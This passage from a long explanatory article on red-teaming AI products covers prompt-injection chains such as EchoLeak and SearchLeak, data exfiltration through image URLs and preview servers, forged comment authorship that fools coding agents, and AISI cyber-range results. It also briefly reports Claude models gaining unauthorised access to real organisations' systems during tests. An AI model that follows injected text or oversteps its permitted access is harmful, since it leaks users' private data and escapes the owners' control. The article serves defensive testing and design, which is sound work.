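| Chain | Entry | Authority borrowed | Way out | What the system accepted without checking |
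|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak (2025) | An email that Copilot retrieved | The employee's access to mail, files and chats | A picture request relayed by Teams | Outside text in the employee's context, and an outside address in a request to an approved service |
| SearchLeak (2026) | A link that filled in the search field | The employee's access to mail, calendar and files | A picture request relayed by Bing | Search text that the employee had not typed, and an outside address in a request to an approved service |
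| Triton (2025) | A request that caused a revealing error message | The server's access to its own private memory | Triton's replies to the attacker, then the captured server itself | The name of a memory area that did not belong to the customer |
| vLLM (2026) | An invalid image and a harmful video | The server program's power to run code | The error message, then the captured server itself | An internal error message, passed on to a stranger |

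## Why do lists of individual findings miss architectural flaws?

A red team usually delivers its results as a list, where each entry describes something the testers made the product do, with a severity rating and a suggested fix. Such a list can easily miss faults like those behind EchoLeak and SearchLeak, which lay in what one part of Copilot accepted from another. Security engineers had terms for this difference long before anyone attacked an LLM.

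### Bugs and flaws

A *bug* is a mistake in the code, and a *flaw* is a mistake in the design. In his March 2006 magazine column *How Flawed Is Microsoft?*, the software security consultant McGraw used the Windows Metafile, an image format from the late 1980s, as his example of a flaw. Microsoft deliberately let these files contain code that runs while the computer decodes the picture. Attackers used this feature to install spyware, and some experts estimated that they compromised at least a million computers. The code did what its designers wanted, but nobody had thought through what an attacker could do with it.

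McGraw, in *Getting Past the Bug Parade*, compares bugs to weak bricks and flaws to badly placed walls and doors, but concedes that some defects are hard to classify. For example, he lists SQL injection among the bugs, and a reviewer can point to the line that pastes a visitor's text into a query. However, *Avoiding the Top 10 Software Security Design Flaws* (Arce, Clark-Fisher and colleagues, 2014), which McGraw co-wrote, treats mixing data with instructions as a design flaw. Both classifications make sense, because one pasted query is a bug, but if developers build all their queries this way, correcting one line leaves the design flaw in place.

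McGraw has said for years that bugs and flaws each cause about half of security problems. In 2006 he based this on discussions with Michael Howard, a security specialist at Microsoft, and in a later article he based it on his own experience and Microsoft's. According to Lattix, a software vendor, he put the share of flaws at more than 50% in Microsoft's data and 60% in his own company's. ADTmag's *Bugs Are Bad, But So Are Flaws* (2014) quotes him as saying that "half of the problem is a design problem". None of these sources includes the underlying counts, and McGraw's company sold software design reviews.

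Arce and colleagues wrote their report for IEEE's Center for Secure Design. IEEE (2014) said the report drew on "real-world data" from leading technology companies. Its preamble says that design flaws lead to breaches of many systems, but gives no proportion. "About half" is therefore an experienced practitioner's estimate for ordinary software. It is a good reason to look for design flaws separately, but the owner of an AI product can't use it to predict how many to expect.

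### From a line of code to a prompt

Suppose a tester's email makes the workplace assistant put a contract price into the web address of a picture. A report that gives only the email and the result is a *surface finding*, a single observed failure without the design fault behind it. The fault is that the display loads pictures from addresses written by a model that has read email from strangers. This is an *architectural flaw*, a fault in how parts are connected or trusted, which remains when any single part is repaired.

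A surface finding differs from a bug report because there may be no line of code to correct. Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft's AI red team note that after a prompt has produced harmful content, testers may not know how often it would work again, why it worked or which other prompts would do the same. When nobody can fully repair an AI weakness, Sinha and colleagues recommend reporting it as a class and recording each working attack separately under it. Conventional security already does this, with one catalogue for types of weakness and another for individual vulnerabilities.

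The argument against relying on a list of working prompts has three steps:

1. Testing a part says little about how the parts combine.
2. A fix aimed at the observed wording leaves the path open.
3. A count of findings measures the tester's effort, not the paths that remain.

### What a prompt-only test would have seen

*A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) examined 470 security advisories about OpenClaw, an agent that can run commands on its user's computer. Three of the advisories, each rated moderate or high, describe weaknesses that form a chain. OpenClaw's messaging code would connect to any server address it received. A tool let the model supply such an address, and the connection carried OpenClaw's access token. Anyone holding the token could change the list of commands that ran without the user's approval. An attacker who influenced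 one tool call could then run code on the user's computer. Suwansathit and colleagues think the assumption behind each weakness was reasonable by itself as long as nobody attacked the system.

Two of Microsoft's operations show how much of an attack a prompt-only test can miss. In one, a script written by the model sent out private user data. Bullwinkel and colleagues had started with reconnaissance, using prompts in languages with little training data to identify the internal Python functions that the script later called. A tester who looked only at prompts and answers would have recorded some function names and an unwanted script, both of which look minor. English prompts alone might not have revealed the names.

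In the other operation, against the video service with the outdated FFmpeg component, a prompt-only test would have found nothing. The owners fixed a known bug by updating FFmpeg. They also fixed a design flaw, which let a program that opened strangers' files reach internal systems, by cutting FFmpeg off from the network. The second change should also limit the damage from FFmpeg's next bug.

One objection is that a strong enough part can protect the whole product. A parameterised query stops SQL injection whatever the model writes, and a tester can confirm this from the query alone. This is a good reason to test parts that enforce a fixed rule. Testing the model gives weaker evidence, because it only measures how often the attacks that somebody tried succeed.

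Testing every combination would also be impractical. Ten tools make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three, even ignoring the order in which the agent uses them. Testers therefore have to use the data-flow diagram to decide which combinations matter.

### Fixing the wording

If the assistant's owner responds to the leaked contract price by blocking the sentence in the tester's email, data can still pass from the mailbox through the model to the display. Something similar happened with ordinary code in OpenClaw, which checked commands against a list of approved ones before running them. In February 2026, its developers fixed three bypasses of this check within three days, treating each as a separate bug. One relied on how a command line joins broken lines, another on a program that starts other programs, and the third on an abbreviated option name.

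All three worked because OpenClaw tried to predict what a command would do from its text. By mid-April, people had filed 77 advisories against this part of the software, and Suwansathit and colleagues attribute having so many in one place to that one assumption. They recommend checking how the computer will interpret a command instead of forbidding more text. Copilot had a comparable problem when, a year after EchoLeak, SearchLeak again sent data out through an approved Microsoft service.

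This step is less convincing when the owner retrains the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe *break-fix cycles*, in which a team repeatedly attacks and repairs a model, and say Microsoft used them on its Phi-3 models. When they tested the later Phi-3.5 models in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, resistance to jailbreaks carried over surprisingly well, even though the final stage of training was only in English. Retraining in response to reported prompts can therefore also help protect a model against unreported ones.

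Bullwinkel and colleagues did not know whether the benefit would extend to languages with less training data, like those their team had used to find the Python functions. Retraining the assistant's model might also make the picture leak rarer, but the display would still load any picture the model's output specified.

### Counting findings

Suppose a red team reports 30 emails that leak data through the assistant's pictures and none that leak it through the send tool. The owner blocks all 30 emails, and the number of working attacks on the list falls to zero. The assistant still has both channels for sending data out, and the report doesn't show whether attacks through the send tool failed or nobody tried any.

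The number of advisories filed for OpenClaw doesn't show whether it was becoming safer, because the count depends strongly on the people looking for flaws. Researchers filed 73 advisories between 31 January and 16 February 2026, 150 in the next 12 days, and 247 from March to mid-April. The second wave arrived while developers were still adding fixes for the first. Suwansathit and colleagues attribute the third wave to a better reporting process and a larger group of researchers.

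Counting findings can also exaggerate the number of design faults. Thirteen advisories described the same mistake in OpenClaw's connections to different chat services. The software decided whom to obey by checking a display name or username, which people can change. Suwansathit and colleagues think one shared identity check, written and audited once, would have prevented all 13.

Counts of findings are somewhat informative when testing effort stays the same. If a team spends a week on each of two versions, uses the same methods and finds 20 leaks in the first and two in the second, the second version probably resists those methods better. Attack success rates make such comparisons easier by fixing the number of tries, but they don't measure resistance to attack routes that the test leaves out.

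The OpenClaw study also sorts the 470 advisories by where the weakness was. Only 11 (2.3%) concerned the model's context, while 240 concerned either the gateway, which connects OpenClaw's parts, or the handling of incoming messages. Prompt tests could still have found more than 2% of the problems, because a prompt can be the way into a weakness elsewhere, as in the chain that started with a tool call. The advisories also reflect what researchers chose to examine.

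The three-step argument rests on cases and reasoning, which are enough to show that prompt lists can miss serious flaws, but not how often this happens. A fairer comparison would look at what two teams found in the same product, one working from a list of prompts and the other from the design documents.

### The charge that red teaming is unsystematic

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises, including tests of Bing Chat, GPT-4 and two versions of Claude, and surveyed 104 research papers. They found no agreement on what red teaming should cover, who should do it or how to report the results. They called the practice "ill-structured" and thought that presenting it as a remedy for every risk came close to security theatre.

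Time limits were part of the problem. Testers recruited from the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes for a task, and some kept returning to one kind of harm because it was easy to produce, so harder areas might have gone completely untested. Expert teams had much more time, six or seven months in two cases. Only half of the exercises resulted in published specific examples, and none led a company to withhold its model.

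Feffer and colleagues relied on public accounts, so they may have missed more careful work inside companies. They also found that every exercise had revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed, so their evidence supports giving red teaming more structure but not replacing it with benchmarks. They recommend that the report name the important areas the team knowingly left untested, which is especially useful when the report is a list of findings.

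They also proposed questions for teams to answer before, during and after a test, on topics such as the threat model, the testers' resources and the criteria for success. Three of them contributed to a 2025 paper by Sinha and colleagues, which advised AI red teams to adopt *rules of engagement*, the written agreement on scope and conduct that conventional red teams make with a system's owner. Microsoft's team published its scheme for describing attacks the same year, but still listed how to standardise red teaming as an open question.

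Tools have become more systematic too. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng et al., 2026) describes an open-source tool from the Chinese technology company Tencent that uses a different method for each layer of a product. It uses more than 1,400 rules to recognise known vulnerabilities in AI software, LLMs to audit the code of tools and hold test conversations with running agents, and a separate set of jailbreak tests for models. Each module produces its own findings and score, so someone still has to work out whether a minor finding in one layer supplies what an attacker needs in another.

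The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning's *No Security Meter for AI* (2026) compares AI security to software security in 1998, when the industry concentrated on buffer overflows and penetration testing. McGraw co-founded the institute, so this is his own view twenty years later rather than independent support for it. The new tools and proposals make a structured test easier to run, but they are poor evidence of how many teams now run one.

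### Would a better model solve the problem?

For each finding, a tester can ask whether the problem would remain if the owner switched to a better model. If it would, the owner has to fix something outside the model.

| Finding | With a better model | Where the lasting repair belongs |
|---|---|---|
| A Microsoft vision model complied with illegal requests written in an image | The problem would probably disappear | The model's safety training |
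| An outdated video component exposed internal resources | No change | The component and its network access |
| The assistant's harness labelled a supplier's request as the user's | Little change, because the model would be right to trust a correct label | The harness's record of where text came from |
| An email made the assistant leak a contract price through a picture | The leak would happen less often | The display |

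The last row is the easiest to misjudge. The owner may install a new model, resend the tester's email, see no leak and close the finding. The old model contributed to the leak, but the display will still send out any data that the next successful injection puts in an image URL.

*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes a problem that appeared with several models. Coding agents read public comments on GitHub, a site where programmers share code and discuss problems. The agents refused commands from people they shouldn't trust. But they received each comment and its author's name as parts of the same text, so an attacker could write a comment that appeared to contain a trusted person's command. The researchers confirmed the problem in coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

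All three agents read the comments through one of two tools made by GitHub. Even a model that perfectly obeyed the rule about trusted authors would fail if it couldn't tell the author's real name from the forged one. A better model might notice some forgeries, but keeping the name separate from the comment would remove the need to guess.

Testers can sometimes run the check instead of imagining it. OpenClaw, for example, lets its owner change models without changing the code that runs the agent. However, if an attack fails with the new model, the owner learns only that this attack failed. If it succeeds, the two models may share a weakness, since every current LLM is vulnerable to some injections.

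For this check, a "better" model is one that resists the attack in question, which may not be the one with the highest score for general ability. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that larger Phi-3 models generally followed instructions more closely, and they warn that this may make a model easier to jailbreak.

### What single findings are good for

Surface findings take little effort to collect. According to the abstract of *Lessons Learned from Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Applications*, a Microsoft talk at BlueHat India (2024), automated testing saved Microsoft's red team close to 160 hours of manual work in one example. The program that scored the answers often broke during tests for harmful content, so people still had to check the results.

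Prompt tests can also find things that a design review misses. Yang and colleagues point out that some weaknesses, such as an agent acting beyond the authority of the person using it, appear only when someone interacts with the running system. A reviewer can see from a diagram that the assistant's model reads outside mail, but has to test the model to learn how readily it follows instructions in that mail.

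Once a team has a working prompt, developers can use it as a *regression test*, repeating it after every change to check that an old problem has not returned. With an LLM, they need to run it more than once each time. If a prompt succeeds 5% of the time, a single run will miss the problem 95% of the time. Developers would need 59 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

A test's expected result also has to be right. OpenClaw's developers had a test that checked whether the agent accepted messages from Telegram usernames on an approved list. The test passed, and the developers treated the behaviour as a feature. After someone reported that usernames were unsafe for approving senders, the developers reversed the expected result, so the same test now fails if the flaw returns.

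A single finding may also be the first sign of an architectural flaw. One OpenClaw advisory reported that a message from one agent session to another looked like an instruction from the user. The developers changed how the software handled every message sent between sessions, though they could have just filtered the reported one. They made the software record each message's origin, show it to the receiving model and keep such messages out of the agent's long-term memory. The model may still ignore the origin label, but the memory rule works whatever the message contains.

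## How does a red team test for chains and report them?

To report paths instead of separate findings, a red team has to plan its tests around an outcome. The tightened version of the workplace assistant is small enough to work through as an example. Its four minor findings form a single path from an outsider's email through the company's preview server to the internet.

### The working order

1. Choose an outcome that the owner can't accept. Here, an outsider receives text from a private contract.
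2. Mark the trust boundaries that the attack has to cross. The outsider's mail has to enter the context. The contract text then has to pass from the model to the browser, from the browser to the preview server, and from there to the internet.
3. Draw the attack tree, including alternatives such as an ordinary link that the user might click.
4. Test each link of the path alone.
5. Test the joins, meaning whether each link really produces what the next one needs, and then run the whole path.

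The outcome should be specific enough that a log can show whether it happened. The team can put a fake contract containing a random marker in a test account and set up its own server outside the company. If the marker reaches that server, the attack has worked without any real contract leaving the company.

Some boundaries are easy to overlook because the data crossing them seems safe. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite a study of GPT-4 and Microsoft Copilot in which someone who intercepted the encrypted answers could reconstruct them from the lengths of their tokens. The attack did not exploit the model, and only a more secure way of transmitting the data could stop it.

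The team doesn't have to test the links in the order an attacker would use them. Checking whether the preview server fetches outside addresses takes a few minutes. If it doesn't, this path won't work, and the team can move on to another branch before sending the model any emails.

The plan should also cover scope and isolation, because misconfigured tests can reach real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in such tests that year.

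### Assuming that the previous step worked

To test a link alone, the tester assumes that the previous link has succeeded and supplies its result by hand.

| Link | What the tester supplies | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| Outside mail enters the same context as private files | An email from an outside account and a question from the test user | The request to the model contains both the email and the test contract |
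| The model follows instructions in the mail | A context that already contains both | The answer contains a picture address with the marker in it |
| The display loads pictures from company servers | A hostile answer in place of the model's | The browser sends the marker to a company server |
| The preview server fetches outside addresses | A request from a browser inside the company | The team's outside server receives the marker |

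The third test replaces the model's answer with hostile text, even though the model might never write such an answer. It shows whether the product is safe under Bullwinkel and colleagues' worst-case assumption about model output, which includes the leak of any private information in the input.

Substituting the model's answer also saves a lot of work. Suppose the tester wants to try 30 ways of writing a picture address, and the model obeys one mail in 20. Testing through the model would take about 20 runs for each way, or 600 in all, compared with 30 using substituted answers. If the model obeyed none of the team's mails, testing through the model would never reach the display, and the display's flaw would go unnoticed until the owner changed models or a more skilled attacker reached it.

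Testing with assumed success doesn't show whether the earlier link would work in practice, or how often. The substituted text may also differ from what the next part would receive. In SearchLeak, for example, Microsoft's safeguard came too late for an answer that was still being written. A tester who gave the display a complete hostile answer would have seen the safeguard work and reported no problem.

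The joins therefore need their own tests. For the assistant, the tester lets the real model write the answer and checks whether the display still recognises the picture address, because the model may have shortened the contract text or the harness may have changed some characters on the way. The tester also checks whether the preview server will accept the browser's own request, with whatever login details it carries.

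Running the whole path checks the separate results. If the model obeys 5% of the time and every other link always works, about 5% of full runs should succeed. If none of 100 full runs succeeds, the team should look for a failed connection between links, because a true 5% rate would produce that result less than 1% of the time.

### When the same test gives different results

The preview server will probably respond the same way to the same request, so a few tries are enough. The model may follow instructions in an email on one run and ignore them on the next, so a report should give the number of attempts on the model as well as the number of successes.

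Before it starts counting, the team should fix the test conditions, including the exact versions of the model and the harness, the setting for output randomness, the developer's instructions, the active filters and the contents of the mailbox. It should also decide in advance how many attempts to make and what counts as a success. Stopping at the first success would make the attack look more reliable than it is, because the team would report a success on the third try as a one-in-three success rate.

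Suppose the model follows the instructions in five of 100 runs. The observed rate is 5%, but another 100 runs would probably give a slightly different rate. The 95% interval is about 2% to 11%, using Wilson's method, a standard formula for proportions. Reporting the interval stops readers from treating small differences as real.

No successes at all still leaves room for a real risk. If the true success rate is p and the tries are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 100 tries is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. The highest rate that would still produce this result at least 5% of the time is

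p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If an attack fails in all 100 tries, its true success rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. When no tries succeed, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tries. An outsider with a 3% chance per email would have about a 78% chance of at least one success in 50 emails, so "no successes in 100" would be a poor reason to close the finding. Lowering the limit to 0.1% would take about 3,000 tries without a success.

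The weak point of this calculation is its assumption that the tries are independent. If the team wrote ten emails and ran each ten times, it made 100 tries but tested only ten wordings. If each wording either always works or never does, those 100 tries give no more information than ten, and up to about 26% of the wordings an attacker might choose could still work. Running each of ten emails ten times is a reasonable way to measure randomness in the model, but a tester looking for an email that works would do better to write 100 different ones.

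The interval also applies only to the kind of attack the team tried. It doesn't cover an attacker who learns from each failure, as in the tests by Nasr and colleagues, because that attacker's emails wouldn't come from the same set the team sampled.

### Scoring a chain

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores each vulnerability separately from 0 to 10, based mainly on how easily an attacker can exploit it and how much that harms confidentiality, integrity and availability. FIRST, a worldwide association of incident-response teams, maintains CVSS and covers chains in a short passage headed "Vulnerability Chaining" in both the *CVSS v3.1 User Guide* and the *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023). Chaining isn't a formal part of the score, but an analyst may score the whole chain as a single attack, using the difficulty of getting in at the start and the harm done at the end. The analyst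 should also list the separate vulnerabilities and their scores alongside the chain's score.

In the assistant example, an analyst who uses the version 3.1 formula and accepts the reasons given for the four minor ratings would score the shared context, the picture loading and the preview server at 0, because none of them discloses anything alone. The fourth flaw, that the model obeys instructions in an email, would score 4.3 because it lets an outsider slightly alter an answer. The chain would score 6.5 as a single attack that discloses confidential files. An owner who repairs only what scores above 5 would therefore repair nothing if the flaws were scored separately.

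Analysts can disagree about the chain's score. The figure of 6.5 assumes that the attack requires user action, because the user has to ask the assistant a question. If the analyst regards that as ordinary use of the product, the score rises to 7.5. If the analyst counts it as user action and also rates the attack's complexity as high because the model is unreliable, the score falls to 5.3. The formula has only two complexity levels, low and high, and no input for a 5% success rate or the number of emails an attacker could send, so the report should state both next to the score.

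Version 4.0 lets the analyst rate harm to other systems separately from harm to the vulnerable one. This helps when a flaw in one server harms another, but someone still has to notice that four findings form a path. The simplest remedy is to give the path its own entry and severity, and refer to it from each finding. A developer who opens the ticket about the preview server will then see why that flaw matters.

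### What a report entry contains

The entry below is for the assistant, with invented results.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Outcome | An outsider received marker text from a private test contract |
| Path | Outside mail, shared context, picture address in the answer, preview server, outside server |
| Assumption broken | Requests to company servers stay inside the company |
| Evidence for each link | Mail and contract in one context: 10 of 10 runs. Model followed the mail: 5 of 100 (2% to 11%). Display loaded the picture from a substituted answer: 10 of 10. Preview server contacted the outside address: 10 of 10 |
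| Evidence for the whole path | 6 of 100 runs (3% to 12%), with no substituted results |
| Severity | 6.5 for the path; 0, 4.3, 0 and 0 for its parts |
| Cheapest break | Make the preview server refuse outside addresses |
| Still open after the break | An ordinary link that the user clicks |
| Retest | Request outside addresses from the server directly, repeat the whole path, then try the link |

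The line that states the broken assumption is the most useful one for the designers, because other features may depend on the same assumption. If the calendar also treats requests to company servers as harmless, its owners need to read this entry even though the team never tested the calendar.

Evidence for each link lets the owner see which results depend on a substitution. If an entry has four successful links but no successful full run, the report should call it a possible path. The path would still be worth fixing, especially if the only missing evidence is how often the model obeys.

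The team suggests which link in the chain would take the least work to break. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, while product teams develop the repairs. The entry therefore has to make sense to people who maintain only one part of the product, or the repair may take a long time, as EchoLeak's did.

Conventional red teams also record what the defenders did. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, a published assessment of an American infrastructure organisation, describes the actions of the team and the defenders, and gives recommendations for the organisation and the makers of its software. The assistant's entry could also record whether the preview server's odd request raised an alert. It would also count as a finding if nobody noticed the team sending 100 hostile mails.

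A retest should do more than resend the original email. The team can test the preview server's new rule directly with various outside addresses. This gives much better evidence than another 100 full runs, most of which would fail at the model and never reach the rule. If the owner had retrained the model instead, the team would have to compare success rates before and after. Suppose successes fell from five in 100 to one in 100. Even if the retraining had done nothing, chance would split the six successes at least this favourably about 11% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that a repair can introduce new risks, and suggest that continual rounds of attack and defence may work better than one. For a chain, each round should include the branches of the attack tree that the repair didn't touch.

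### What PyRIT adds

PyRIT is the open-source framework that Microsoft's team wrote when it had too many products to test by hand. It contains collections of prompts, automated attack strategies, converters that rewrite a prompt in another form (such as an encoding), and scorers that rate text or other output. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that testing at scale also helps them estimate how likely a failure is.

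PyRIT's breadth is most useful on the model link, where the team needs hundreds of different emails. It can do less for the joins unless somebody connects it to them. Users can write their own interface to a target, so a tester could have PyRIT email its prompts to the test account and check the outside server for the marker. Checking for the marker would also avoid a known weakness of automatic scoring, because it doesn't depend on a model's judgment. Bullwinkel and colleagues find that models judge simple matters such as hate speech well but are less reliable in specialised fields, including cybersecurity.

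People still have to choose the outcome and design the path. Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting with simple techniques, which often work as well as mathematically optimised attacks and which real attackers are more likely to use. Optimised attacks typically need full access to the model, which most commercial products don't allow.

### AI systems that carry out long chains

PyRIT runs the attacks that a tester sets up, but AI agents can now plan and carry out long attacks by themselves. The best public measurements of this ability come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation. AISI builds *cyber ranges*, which are simulated networks for practising attacks. Its range "The Last Ones" involves a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours.

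AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported in April 2026 that Anthropic's model was the first to finish the range. It finished in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer *checkpoint*, or version, of the same model finished in six of ten attempts.

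| Reported | Model | Range | Runs completed successfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| December 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
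| December 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

The rise from three to six in ten is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 95% intervals (about 11% to 60% and 31% to 83%) overlap widely. But the newer checkpoint also finished Cooling Tower, which no model had done before. A company that tested its product with the April version and recorded only "Claude Mythos Preview" could not tell which checkpoint it had used.

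The token budget also matters, because an agent that fails to find a chain on a small budget may find it on a larger one. AISI gave each run up to 100 million tokens, and the models were still making progress at that limit. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a run of that size cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, and GLM-5.2, which anyone can download, got about as far for an estimated $46.

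AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder test that followed in December. The builders of The Last Ones arranged its vulnerabilities into a chain, but nobody deliberately planted a route through Zero Energy, and its security controls were stronger. Both Astra models solved it in every run that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. One further GPT-6 Astra run ended early because of an infrastructure problem, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) gives median solution times and costs of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

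These runs were also an accidental case of assumed-success testing. A router misconfiguration let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outer machines, although they still had no login credentials. AISI calls this "assumed compromise" and plans to run future tests from both outside and inside the network. The results are therefore strong evidence about what the models can do once they reach the internal network, but much weaker evidence about whether they could have got there.

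A range is also easier to attack than a defended company. The Last Ones has no active defenders and does not penalise a model for setting off alerts. Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team, human or AI, to respond. It also had no real users or cloud login services, and one set of Windows protections was switched off for technical reasons. AISI disabled the models' own safeguards too, so the public versions may be less capable of the attack or less willing to attempt it.

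The UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which had advised on the range, said the result was neither proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation nor evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that the centre also thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

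The results also leave a gap for a team testing an AI product, because the AI in the ranges attacks conventional machines and services. The published descriptions mention no assistant that reads strangers' mail. An agent that can work through 32 steps in such a network is persistent enough to look for a path from a mailbox to a preview server, but the results don't measure whether it would recognise one. The team could test this by giving the agent an isolated copy of the assistant and the marker as its goal.

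AISI has tried something similar on its own systems. Over two weeks, its staff used several leading models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of their research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, one of which would have let an attacker impersonate other users.

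## Which design changes break the chains, and what do they cost?

Nobody can guarantee that a model will ignore a stranger's instructions, but a designer can limit what happens when it follows them. To find what to limit, the designer assumes an attacker wrote the model's output and works out what the rest of the product, such as the tightened assistant's display and preview server, would do with it. David C wants designers to focus more on ordinary software that constrains these actions than on keeping hostile text away from the model. These constraints usually mean giving up a feature that somebody wanted.

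### Dropping to the sender's privileges

The simplest constraint is the Willison and Bista rule, quoted by David C, that an LLM processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. An outsider can only add messages to the user's mailbox, so once the assistant has read an outsider's message, it must not open files, search the rest of the mailbox or send mail as the user. It may still tell the user what the message says.

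The rule as quoted covers one party at a time. If a context contains text from several people, the natural extension is to allow only what all of them may do. Writing P(i) for the set of actions that person i may take, the harness would allow

P(1) ∩ P(2) ∩ … ∩ P(n)

The assistant then loses almost every tool once a single outside email enters its context, even if everything else there came from the user. It can no longer read a supplier's offer, look up the contract and send a reply in one session. The user could instead ask for a summary of the offer, then start a new session and dictate the reply.

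The rule works only if the harness tracks whose text is in the context. If a supplier's sentence comes back in a summary labelled as the user's, the privileges will not drop. The display also has to count as a tool, since it can send data out. Similarly, *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), an OpenAI guide for companies, says that a valid credential may give an agent access to a system without settling which actions are authorised, so security teams must verify whom the agent is acting for.

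### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, warns against combining three capabilities in one agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An attacker can easily steal data from an agent that has all three. The workplace assistant has all three, and removing any of them costs it something:

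- Without private data, it could summarise a message that the user pastes in, but not search the mailbox or files.
- Without untrusted content, it could read colleagues' mail but not mail from customers or suppliers.
- Without a way out, it could not send mail, load outside pictures or show links that the user can click.

The last option probably does the least harm to this product, because the user can still read the answer and send a reply by hand. Vendors tend to choose it too. Willison lists leaks in more than a dozen products and says the vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route the data left by. Vendors can't do this for people who connect tools from different suppliers themselves.

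The trifecta is about stolen data. An email that makes an agent delete the user's calendar does its damage without any way out. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers this case as well. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in a session:

- [A] It processes untrustworthy input.
- [B] It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
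- [C] It can change things or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three must not work unsupervised. A person has to approve its actions, or there must be another reliable check.

Meta applies the rule to an email assistant much like this one. With B and C, it reads mail only from trusted senders, so it can't help a new customer. With A and C, it has no sensitive data. Meta suggests this for a test environment, but it would leave a real mail assistant with little to do. With A and B, it can send mail freely only to trusted recipients, and a person must check any draft to a stranger. An agent may also change configuration during a session. For example, it could browse the internet first, then permanently switch off outside communication before opening internal documents.

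The tightened assistant appears to comply by having only A and B, since it asks before sending mail and loads pictures only from company servers. But the preview server gives it C as well, because the designer assumed that requests to company servers stay inside the company. EchoLeak and SearchLeak both used approved Microsoft services in the same way. The hard part of applying either rule is therefore listing every way data can leave.

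### What each design pattern forbids

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while they depend on current kinds of language model. They recommend building agents that can do only certain tasks. Once such an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for the text to trigger an action with harmful effects. They describe six patterns:

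| Pattern | What it forbids | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | Tool results never return to the model, which only picks from a fixed list of actions | Influence the choice, if it is in the request itself |
| Plan then execute | Tool results cannot change the list of planned actions | Change the content of a planned action |
| Map-reduce | A model that reads one document has no harmful tools and may pass on only a restricted result, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
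| Dual LLM | The model that plans and uses tools never reads untrusted text | Corrupt a value that the planning model uses without seeing |
| Code then execute | Untrusted text cannot change a program written beforehand | Corrupt a value that the program uses |
| Context minimisation | The user's prompt is no longer in the context when the model writes its reply | Influence the action chosen before its removal |

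For the workplace assistant, an action selector would be safe but nearly useless, because the model could open a message but not summarise it. Map-reduce would suit a request to find this month's invoices. A separate model call would check each message and answer yes or no, so a hostile message could at worst be misclassified as an invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues match their own email and calendar assistant with three patterns: plan then execute, dual LLM, and code then execute.

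Those three allow more useful work but give an attacker more options. If a user asks to have today's schedule sent to her boss, a hostile calendar entry can rewrite the message her boss receives, though it can't add a recipient.

### CaMeL, step by step

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, combines the dual-LLM and code-then-execute patterns with checks on each tool call. Suppose the user asks the workplace assistant to send the warehouse the delivery date from Anna's last email.

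1. A *privileged* model receives the request and writes a short program. It has not seen the email.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The search tool returns the email, and the interpreter stores it under a name. The privileged model never reads it.
3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the email and returns the date.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. The date came from an outside email and the warehouse's address came from the user.
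5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the values and their origins against security rules. One rule might let text from outside mail go to colleagues but stop contract text from going to an address found only in an email.

The program could look like this:

```
mail = find_latest_mail(sender="Anna")
date = quarantined_model("What is the delivery date?", mail)
send_mail(to="warehouse", text=date)
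```

If Anna's email also contains an instruction to open the payroll folder, nothing happens, because the quarantined model can't open folders and no line of the program does so. But the email could make the quarantined model return the wrong date, which the warehouse would then receive.

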